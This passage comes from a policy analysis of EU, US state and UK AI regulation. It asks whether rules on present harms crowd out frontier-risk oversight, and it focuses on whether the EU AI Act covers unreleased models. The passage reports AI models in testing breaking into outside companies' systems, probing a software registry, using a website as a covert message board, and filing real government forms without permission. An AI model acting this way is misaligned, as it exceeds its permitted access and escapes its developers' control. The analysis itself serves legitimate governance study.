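Some of the work does fall on the same officials. Many of the tasks listed in the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act AI Office responsibilities infographic* (2024) concern the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Officials in Brussels have to give each body an identification number, keep a public list of them, coordinate their work, and investigate any that seem incompetent. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission, by August 2027, to publish guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with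 other product laws and specify which requirements companies can skip because another law already covers them. By September 2027, the Commission must also give companies a template for monitoring their systems after sale.

These tasks could take time away from work on frontier models, especially for lawyers, who can move between the two halves of the Act fairly easily. Experts in biological weapons are unlikely to spend much time on administrative tasks such as assigning identification numbers. The crowding-out claim is most plausible for managers and legal staff, and for money not yet committed to particular posts.

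### How many people does the AI Office have?

In 2023 the German conservative Axel Voss objected to a broad high-risk category for text generators. In December 2024 he complained that the Office was far too small. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) wrote that it had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, and asked for more than 200.

On these figures, about 55 people in the Office were working on something other than the Act. The Office also has separate units that promote AI research and adoption in Europe. If the frontier team was competing with other teams in the Office, it was at least as likely to be competing with the people promoting AI as with those protecting job applicants, who were presumably among the 30 working on the Act.

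The team that evaluates models stayed small. It had 36 people in late July 2026, just before the Office received its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two months later, The New York Times counted about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit. The two figures may well describe the same team at nearly the same size, since "about 40" could be 36 rounded up.

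A report by the think tank Pour Demain, summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the size of the unit in July. Pour Demain wants strong supervision, but even a much lower estimate would leave the unit short of staff. It has to oversee several of the world's richest technology companies, each of which can assign more people to a single model than the EU has for all of them.

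On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional people for the Office, though not all of them are for frontier risk. In the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, McNeil (2026) describes the team's targets as sexually explicit material, fake photos and cyber threats to infrastructure. Nair (2026), in the trade publication Forkast, reports that the Office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with a deadline in September. These may be the same posts the Commission announced in July.

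Staff numbers also exclude outside help. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports both the Office and the national authorities. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on its scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender of €9.08 million for contractors to help the Office monitor these models and assess their risks. This money was for the risks that proponents of the crowding-out claim say the EU neglected. The tender also shows that the Office expected to need skills it did not have.

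### Who or what do the critics blame?

Voss repeated the complaint in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises his remarks on a Politico podcast, where he said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be. The Turkish news site Haberler also reported the criticism, in *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026). Stan mentions an earlier letter about the Office's resources, which Voss and four other members of the Parliament had written that May.

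Voss belongs to the same party as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, so his criticism was not routine opposition. But it gives the crowding-out claim very little support. In the same interview, Voss said the Commission had neglected AI liability, the rules on who pays when an AI system causes damage. Liability matters to people whom AI has already harmed, and the Commission had dropped its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. Voss evidently thinks Brussels has done too little about both problems.

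The New York Times article, by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, appeared on 27 September and drew on more than 20 interviews. According to Uuk's summary, Satariano and Kang reported that fears about competitiveness were slowing the Act's implementation and that staffing and budget constraints were hampering enforcement. They also reported that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because Europe might suffer economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

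In this account, neither Voss nor the Times reporters attribute the shortage of safety staff to work on discrimination, privacy or consumer protection. Transformer does describe competition for staff, but from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025 to do more work on AI safety, which matters in a unit this small.

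A focus on present harms could still crowd out preparation for catastrophic risk indirectly, through the political backlash described earlier. Companies have complained for years that the high-risk rules hurt competitiveness, and this may have made it harder to fund model evaluators too. Feeling against those rules is still strong. Raposo (2026), for example, considers them overregulation and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, on Verfassungsblog, that the amendment only bought time.

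But the backlash does not seem to have spread to the whole Act. The 2026 amendment delayed the rules on uses but did not weaken the duties on frontier models, even though legislators had months to change the text and some of the companies lobbying them would have welcomed weaker duties. The amendment also requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but it names no sum and leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged, so nobody has to hire a particular number of people. A recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, whereas the posts that Nair describes are for contract staff. Backlash may have made funding harder to find, but there is no direct evidence of that yet.

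The postponement is so far a weak test of whether work on high-risk uses has been holding back work on frontier models. If it has, the delay should free people to work on frontier models. But the amendment took effect only in late July 2026, and legislators gave the extra time to officials who were behind with their preparations. Those officials still have to finish the standards and guidelines, so the safety unit might not grow before 2028 even if high-risk work does take staff away from frontier models.

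### The new work at the AI Office

Another part of the amendment could increase competition inside the AI Office. It makes the Office solely responsible for most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, a category that now includes ChatGPT. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, such as those used by the police and the courts.

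If the developer of a frontier model also sells a tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, will have to make sure that the tool meets the high-risk requirements from December 2027. A national authority that suspects the tool breaks the rules can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. Members of the public can also send complaints. The Office is already responsible for enforcing the new ban on sexual images against the companies it supervises.

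One small office is responsible for both biased software and models that might help someone make a weapon, which is the situation the crowding-out claim describes. A complaint from an identifiable victim, with a deadline attached, may well get attention before a risk that has not yet caused harm. The Office has partial safeguards, since it can recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules on these systems, and providers pay for any certification tests it arranges. But the fines go to the EU's general budget, so a successful case against a hiring tool would not pay for another model evaluator.

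## Do the EU rules reach a dangerous model before its release?

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each disclosed that models they were testing internally had reached outside organisations' computer systems. Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and that a Google model got into the systems of three companies.

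These incidents are the strongest evidence for the design version of the crowding-out claim. The EU's duties to evaluate a frontier model, secure it and report serious incidents apply to companies that place models on the market. Tying duties to market placement comes from product law, and it works for most products because a faulty toaster, for example, rarely hurts anyone outside the factory before it is sold. But a model that can break into other companies' computers may do so in its first week of testing. If the Act's duties begin only at release, they come too late to prevent that, no matter how many catastrophic risks the Code of Practice lists.

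Lawyers still dispute whether this gap exists. Even if it does, the design version of the crowding-out claim holds only if concern about present harms caused the gap.

### The definitions, read together

Suppose a company has just trained a very capable model and is testing its hacking skills, but has no customers for it yet. Does the company have any duties under the AI Act?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. This training threshold is a hundredth of the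 computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the imaginary model easily qualifies.

But the definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for others to distribute or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. A company is a model's provider only if it develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name.

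Together, these definitions seem to leave the company with no duties. The company is not yet a provider because it has not placed the model on the market. Since it is using the model only for research and development, the model is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act either. It therefore cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the duties to evaluate, protect and report apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 2(8) supports this reading, since it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

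Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on unreleased models and the law, combines the definitions in this way and calls the result a structural gap. It attributes the gap to legislators imagining a model as a finished object that a company builds and then releases. In practice, companies keep retraining existing models, and a model still in development can already do most of what the released one will do. However, the article concludes that there is real room to argue about whether a provider's duties cover tests before release.

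Recital 97 of the Act leaves the question open. It says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which seems to leave no gap. But the next sentence repeats the exception for models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release. A defender of the narrow reading can say that "always" applies to every model with systemic risk, and that a model still in research isn't one yet. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

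Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase probably does not cover a model that left a laboratory by accident during a test and ended up on another company's servers. The Act uses it for a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software on a few wards.

### The Commission's reading

The European Commission says its powers begin before a model's release. It told Tech Policy Press, where Soares's article appeared, that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the main and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.) When journalists asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,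 to slow the development of the most advanced models, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

The Commission held the same view before the incidents. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, and require providers to assess systemic risk continuously from then on. A company may also have to notify the Commission before training is complete, because it plans large runs in advance and so knows roughly how much computing power it will use and whether the model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. It would be odd for legislators to require notice about an unfinished model if they had meant the Act not to cover such models.

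This argument is strong for a model that its developer later sells in the EU, but weaker for one that never goes on sale. Two companies might each test a new model in July. The first releases its model in the EU in October. It is then plainly a provider, and the AI Office can ask what it did about the risks in July. The second decides in August that its model is too dangerous to sell and keeps it in the laboratory. On the narrow reading, the second company never had any duties, even though its model was the one judged too dangerous. In July nobody could have told the companies' legal positions apart, because the difference depends on a decision that neither had yet made.

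The Commission's broad definition of a "model" would close part of this gap. Under the guidelines, everything a company develops from the same large pre-training run is one model. So if a company takes a model already on sale in Europe and trains it further for an experiment, the experimental version counts as a later stage of that model, and the duties continue. Companies often work this way, so the approach may cover many internal tests. It would not cover an experiment with a newly pre-trained model.

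Companies had asked for more certainty. The AI Office had said it would explain how the duties apply during development, but the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines. The guidelines define when a model's lifecycle begins but not what happens if the company never releases it. Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, they are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

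Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. Gori describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around terms such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and thinks using the Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The EU's law on defective products has a similar problem, because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it.

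The AI Office's strongest powers are to make a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These measures do little about a model that has not been released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin complained to Soares that a provider can also respond to an order by shutting down one model and using another. Pandit would prefer the Office to specify safeguards, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such safeguards would also be useful before release, if the Office has the authority to order them.

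### Models that stay inside the company

Besides testing unreleased models, companies use them for ordinary work, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the most detailed analysis of how the Act applies to such use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers in-house use, but thinks the better reading is that it covers most of it.

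The argument relies on the Act's distinction between models and systems. The Act covers a model once its developer places it on the market. It covers a system once somebody places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into one of the developer's own systems and puts that system into service.

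Suppose a company gives its programmers an unreleased model to write code with. The model alone is a large file of numbers, so the programmers also need a program that sends it instructions, shows it files and runs the code it writes. The model and that program together form a system, and the company puts the system into service in the Union once staff in its Paris office start using it. On Pistillo's reading, the model is then on the market, even though no customer has seen it.

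However, Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. This exemption probably covers a model that sorts the canteen's invoices but not the coding example, since an AI company's code is how it makes its products. If all the programmers work in San Francisco, the company has not supplied the system for use in the EU, and Pistillo has to rely on a different provision, which covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU.

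Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. An AI company might argue that all its experiments are science. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at a product separately. For comparison, EU chemicals law relaxes some of its rules for scientific research that uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model built to study how deception arises would count as science, but work to make the company's next model more capable would not. Pistillo admits that the line is blurred, since a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next product. Some pure science is also done on a huge scale, as at CERN's particle collider.

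Pistillo's best argument is that if the Act covered in-house systems but not general-purpose models used in-house, it would regulate a company's simple internal software and leave out the company's most capable models. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that. Still, odd results are common in laws that several institutions amend in a hurry, and the chapter on models was added late.

In September, Andrš applied the question to the Hugging Face incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", so the case involved more than a product a few weeks from launch. Andrš argues that models never released to the public may still come under the EU AI Act, and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. He adds that the question will matter more as AI systems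 do more of the work of building their successors, since companies do most of that work in-house.

But even Pistillo, whose reading of the Act is among the broadest, says it excludes research and testing done before a model is deployed, even internally. If a company finishes training a model on Monday and tests its hacking skills on Tuesday, before any employee has used it for work, it has not yet put the model into service. The Act would then cover those tests only under the Commission's view that duties start with pre-training, and that view is least secure for a model that the company never releases. So the gap is probably smaller than the definitions alone suggest, but it still includes the first tests of a new model, when its developer knows least about what the model can do.

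### Which incidents must a company report?

Incident reporting is the easiest part of the Act to check, because a company either sent the AI Office a report or did not. OpenAI sent one about the Hugging Face incident. In an October Lawfare article, Bastians and Herbosch argued that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model escapes from a test, explores another company's network and leaves without damaging anything, the escape may not meet this definition. Regulators would still want to know about it, because the next model might do damage.

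For example, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, but Anthropic still told the American government about the incident. It seems to have caused no serious harm, but the model had repeatedly acted on a live government website without permission.

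The Code of Practice helps because companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to do more than the text of the Act requires. The law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, explains that signatories must track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before it is in use. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches also fits the summer's incidents better than a list of deaths and damaged property does. But these commitments are promises by the companies that sign, and a company that has not signed can argue about the definitions instead.

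*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also criticizes the EU because it does not require an independent investigation after a report or make companies routinely share what they have learned with other developers. Another company could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistakes without having broken any obligation to know about them.

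### What the AI Office did

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after the Office gained its enforcement powers. Soares reports that the questions covered how the companies protect their models from security threats, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor models after release. Only the first two topics can apply to a model before its release. A company that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

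The Commission also pressed some providers that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Those summaries mainly serve copyright holders and others interested in what a model was trained on, so the Office was working on a present harm and on security in the same weeks. The letters about training data were a small job compared with the security questions, and nobody has reported that they delayed anything.

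In September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws. The company had also not reported an earlier case in which its models used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

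It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. The duty to report already existed in May, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it, but the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. The Hugging Face incident seems to have been the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, and Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. OpenAI may have had nothing to report about RubyGems if its own account is right, but the case for a report is much stronger if the researchers are right. The Office would need the company's records to find out, and it depended on outsiders to learn about this case at all.

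In October the AI Office demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in their cybersecurity tests, as Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation and reports that it raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Commission's questions to the two companies still led Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) in late November. By then the Office had also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, on its enforcement work and recent incidents.

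These steps show that the Commission is willing to act on its broad reading, but they don't test whether that reading is legally correct. A company can answer a letter without accepting that it had to, and most companies will want good relations with an office that can restrict their sales in Europe. The question will reach a court only if the Commission fines a company, or orders it to do something about an unreleased model, and the company objects. Uuk, who supports strong enforcement, wrote that requests for information are not enough on their own. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

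### Do laws written only for frontier developers have the same gap?

Three American states have passed laws that cover only frontier developers: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. If concern about present harms caused the gap in the EU rules, these laws should not have the same gap, because they never dealt with hiring software or credit scoring.

California's law differs from the AI Act in how a company comes under it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model with enough computing power, so the law applies before the company has a model to sell. The largest of these developers must also say how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Pistillo points out that the AI Act has no such express wording. Lawyers need a chain of definitions and a recital to apply the Act to a model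 that a company uses in-house.

The American laws still tie some of their main duties to release. Huxiu notes that in both California and Illinois, a developer must publish its transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially changed model. Illinois lists development among the activities its law covers, but both states check indirectly on what happens inside companies. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

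New York's law is harder to use as evidence, because lawmakers rewrote much of it to resemble California's after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version required a written safety protocol before a developer deployed a frontier model, and it counted the developer's own use as deployment. But it exempted training and evaluating models. Its drafters were concerned only with catastrophic harm, yet they left out the same stage of development that the AI Act's research exception seems to leave out.

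| Law | Duties that wait for release | What reaches a model earlier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most duties, on the narrow reading | Notice to the Commission before training ends; in-house use that supports a product or affects people's rights |
| California, SB 53 | Public transparency report | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Public transparency report | Yearly outside audit; development among the activities covered |
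| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Written safety protocol | The developer's own use, except for training and testing |

On reporting, the EU did better than California. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face, a technology company, did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. That threshold mostly requires a death, an injury, or harm already caused by a catastrophic risk. Because California's law is concerned only with catastrophe, it did not require a report of the clearest warning of the year, while the EU's AI Office, which also deals with copyright and discrimination, received one. A list of serious incidents that includes lesser harms is more likely to catch early signs of greater harm.

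So the state laws share part of the gap, because they also attach duties to release. Present-harm framing is a poor explanation for this, since legislators have other reasons to choose release. It is easy to date, it is when the public first gets access to a model, and companies object to publishing documents about unfinished work.

The difference over internal use gives the design version some support. Timing could explain part of the difference, because California passed SB 53 in September 2025, almost two years after EU negotiators agreed on their text, and much of the research on in-house use that Pistillo cites dates from 2025. But timing cannot explain all of it. Work on SB 1047, California's failed bill of 2024, began within months of the EU deal, and the bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before they began training. The people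 writing this law for frontier models were evidently already thinking about the period before release. The EU negotiators were adding a chapter to a product law, and they kept that law's starting point.

That is evidence against modelling the AI Act on product law. It would be evidence against concern for rights only if that concern had led to the product model, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, suggests it didn't. The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data, whether or not it has put anything on the market, so a company has to obey it even when using customer records in internal experiments. If the Commission had modelled the AI Act on this rights law instead, the Act might have covered unreleased models from the beginning.

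Concern about rights even widens the Act's reach in one place. The exemption for internal processes in *Recital 97* ends where people's rights are affected, and the Commission's guidelines accordingly treat such use as placing a model on the market. If an AI company used an unreleased model to rank applicants for jobs in its Paris office, it would have the duties of a provider. Nobody wrote a similar clause for a model that might break into a power company, although it would have taken one more line and the clause about rights did not prevent it.

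## What happened in the United States and Britain?

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied before a developer began training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because he said it ignored how people would use AI. The veto may be a case in which a focus on how AI is used stopped a law meant to prevent catastrophe.

### Newsom's reasons

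In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This would be a good argument against a clumsy law on discrimination, but it is much weaker against a law on catastrophic risk, because the model behind a recipe helper may still be able to attack a power grid.

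Another of Newsom's reasons conflicts with this one. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. That is an argument for covering more models rather than for regulating uses. Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, and he worried about holding back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

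Some of those companies had opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among its opponents, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A governor is unlikely to write in a public veto message that companies asked for the veto, so we can't tell from the message alone how much the opposition mattered.

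Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in September 2025 is better evidence. Like SB 1047, it applies to developers according to the computing power they use, regardless of what their systems are used for. If the objection about uses had decided his veto of SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The two measures differ more in what they require. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have created a state board to oversee frontier models and required companies to have a way to turn off the models they controlled. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The burden on companies therefore explains Newsom's change of position better than the objection about uses does.

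When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The same legislature had also passed SB 1047, by 41 to 9 in the Assembly, so it had found time for both known risks and catastrophic ones.

A supporter of the crowding-out claim could reply that the other bills gave Newsom political cover. A governor who has just signed a dozen AI laws can veto a bill about catastrophic risk without looking careless, and Newsom did cite those laws in his veto message as proof of action. This is a plausible sixth way for present-harm work to crowd out frontier work, but it would be more convincing if Newsom had kept vetoing frontier bills.

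### Did Colorado's law cause a backlash?

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, SB 205, is the obvious case to check for a political backlash. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy rights group EPIC, reports that Governor Jared Polis had "reservations" when he signed it. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Polis called a special session in August 2025 to amend it, but legislators could not agree on changes and only postponed it to 30 June 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about high costs for businesses and state and local government.

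In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to block states from enforcing their own AI laws and announced a task force to challenge those laws in court. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) quotes the order's claim that Colorado's ban might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*.

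Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), it removes the duty of developers and their customers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies must keep documents and give people certain information and rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

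The 2024 law never took effect, but its opponents kept using it as an example. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the law.

Some of this fits the backlash version of the argument well. Colorado's discrimination law had become a symbol of bad AI regulation, and the president used it in his order to justify an attack on state AI laws in general, including the frontier laws. Without the Colorado law, he would have needed another example.

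The federal government might easily have found a reason to oppose state AI laws even if none of them had dealt with bias. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and a state AI law on any subject could conflict with that. Before the order, a federal moratorium on state AI laws was already under discussion, and Polis had supported the idea at first, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). Companies that operate in every state also have a reason to want one set of rules, whether or not any state regulates bias.

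Musk's record also suggests that opponents of a discrimination law do not always turn against frontier laws. He cautiously supported SB 1047, and his company later challenged Colorado's discrimination law in court.

The most direct threat to the state frontier laws was a draft bill that two members of the House of Representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase that describes California's SB 53 better than Colorado's law, which was mostly about automated decisions. But according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Its sponsors were offering to replace the state frontier laws with a federal one, not reacting to Colorado's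 mistakes.

### The frontier laws that passed

Frontier bills still became law despite Colorado's troubles, which suggests that those troubles did not turn politicians against AI regulation in general. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Colorado's unsuccessful special session. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month of Trump's order, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed its law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them not to do.

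The backlash may have weakened these laws without stopping them. For example, fear of a federal challenge may have encouraged New York to rewrite the RAISE Act. But lobbying by AI companies would explain the change equally well.

Discrimination bills do not seem to have beaten frontier AI bills in the competition for legislators' time and sponsors, though that competition is harder to measure. In 2025 California's legislators considered AB 1018, on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing, and SB 7, on employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. AB 1018 stalled. SB 7 passed, but Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53. Illinois passed a law against employers' discriminatory use of AI in 2024 and still passed a frontier law two years later.

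New York is the closest thing to a direct test, because the same legislator sponsored bills for both causes. Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and, in January of the year it passed, introduced a bill against algorithmic discrimination. The discrimination bill did not pass that year, and any time Bores spent on it did not stop the RAISE Act from passing.

These three states are not a fair sample, since all of them passed frontier laws. If the only legislator interested in AI in another state spent two years on a hiring bill and had no time left to write a frontier bill, that would be an example of displacement, but the state would not appear in any list of frontier bills, passed or failed. A good test would compare what legislators planned at the start of a session with what they introduced, but nobody seems to have done this.

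### What happened when Britain dropped bias

The displacement version also predicts that frontier work should grow when a government stops working on present harms. Britain is a possible test. On 14 February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

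The AI Security Institute did well afterwards. The government's June 2025 spending plans gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. By mid-2026 it described itself as having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Among other things, it studied whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade control. A minister told the House of Lords that it also had access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute and £165 million for a biosecurity programme.

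The displacement version predicts this pattern, but the bias work can hardly have freed much money. Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute, said in the announcement that its work "won't change". *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), his statement to Parliament ten days later, described security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". If this is true, the institute had few people it could move from bias to work on biological weapons.

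Kyle may have exaggerated the continuity. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original 2023 mandate, which included social harms. The government had a reason to play this down, since the announcement alarmed people who wanted a broader institute. The critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* include Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. But even if a few researchers were transferred, they would account for very little of a budget this size.

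The government also replaced the institute's work on bias with work on other present harms. The renamed institute got a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These problems have little to do with loss of control. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that work on bias would continue elsewhere in the same department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. Britain therefore kept working on fairness but separated that work from frontier testing.

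Several other things changed at about the same time. AI models became much better at hacking, which made the AI Security Institute more valuable to the security services. The chancellor who provided the October 2026 money was not the one who set the 2025 budget, and the money followed a summer of AI break-ins. The £240 million may also have mostly continued existing funding, since it equals about three and a half years at £66 million a year. The institute has also moved within government. Its own site put it in the science department, but the government's website now lists it under the Cabinet Office.

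Calling the institute a security body may have helped it more than dropping bias as a topic did, because governments find it easier to fund protection from attack than something as vague as "safety". If so, the ambiguity of the word "safety" had hurt frontier research, but this does not show that bias researchers had been using up the money.

The institute received more money but no legal powers. In October 2024, before the institute's change of name, Feryal Clark, a junior minister in Kyle's department, told Parliament that the government intended to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI, and to give the institute a basis in law (Clark 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The following July, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", by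 the existing regulators (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Her answer allowed for exceptions, but five months after dropping bias from the institute's work, the government had still not introduced the binding rules. She was answering a question about frontier testing with the argument for regulating uses, as the three governments that opposed the EU's model rules had done in 2023.

### The American institute

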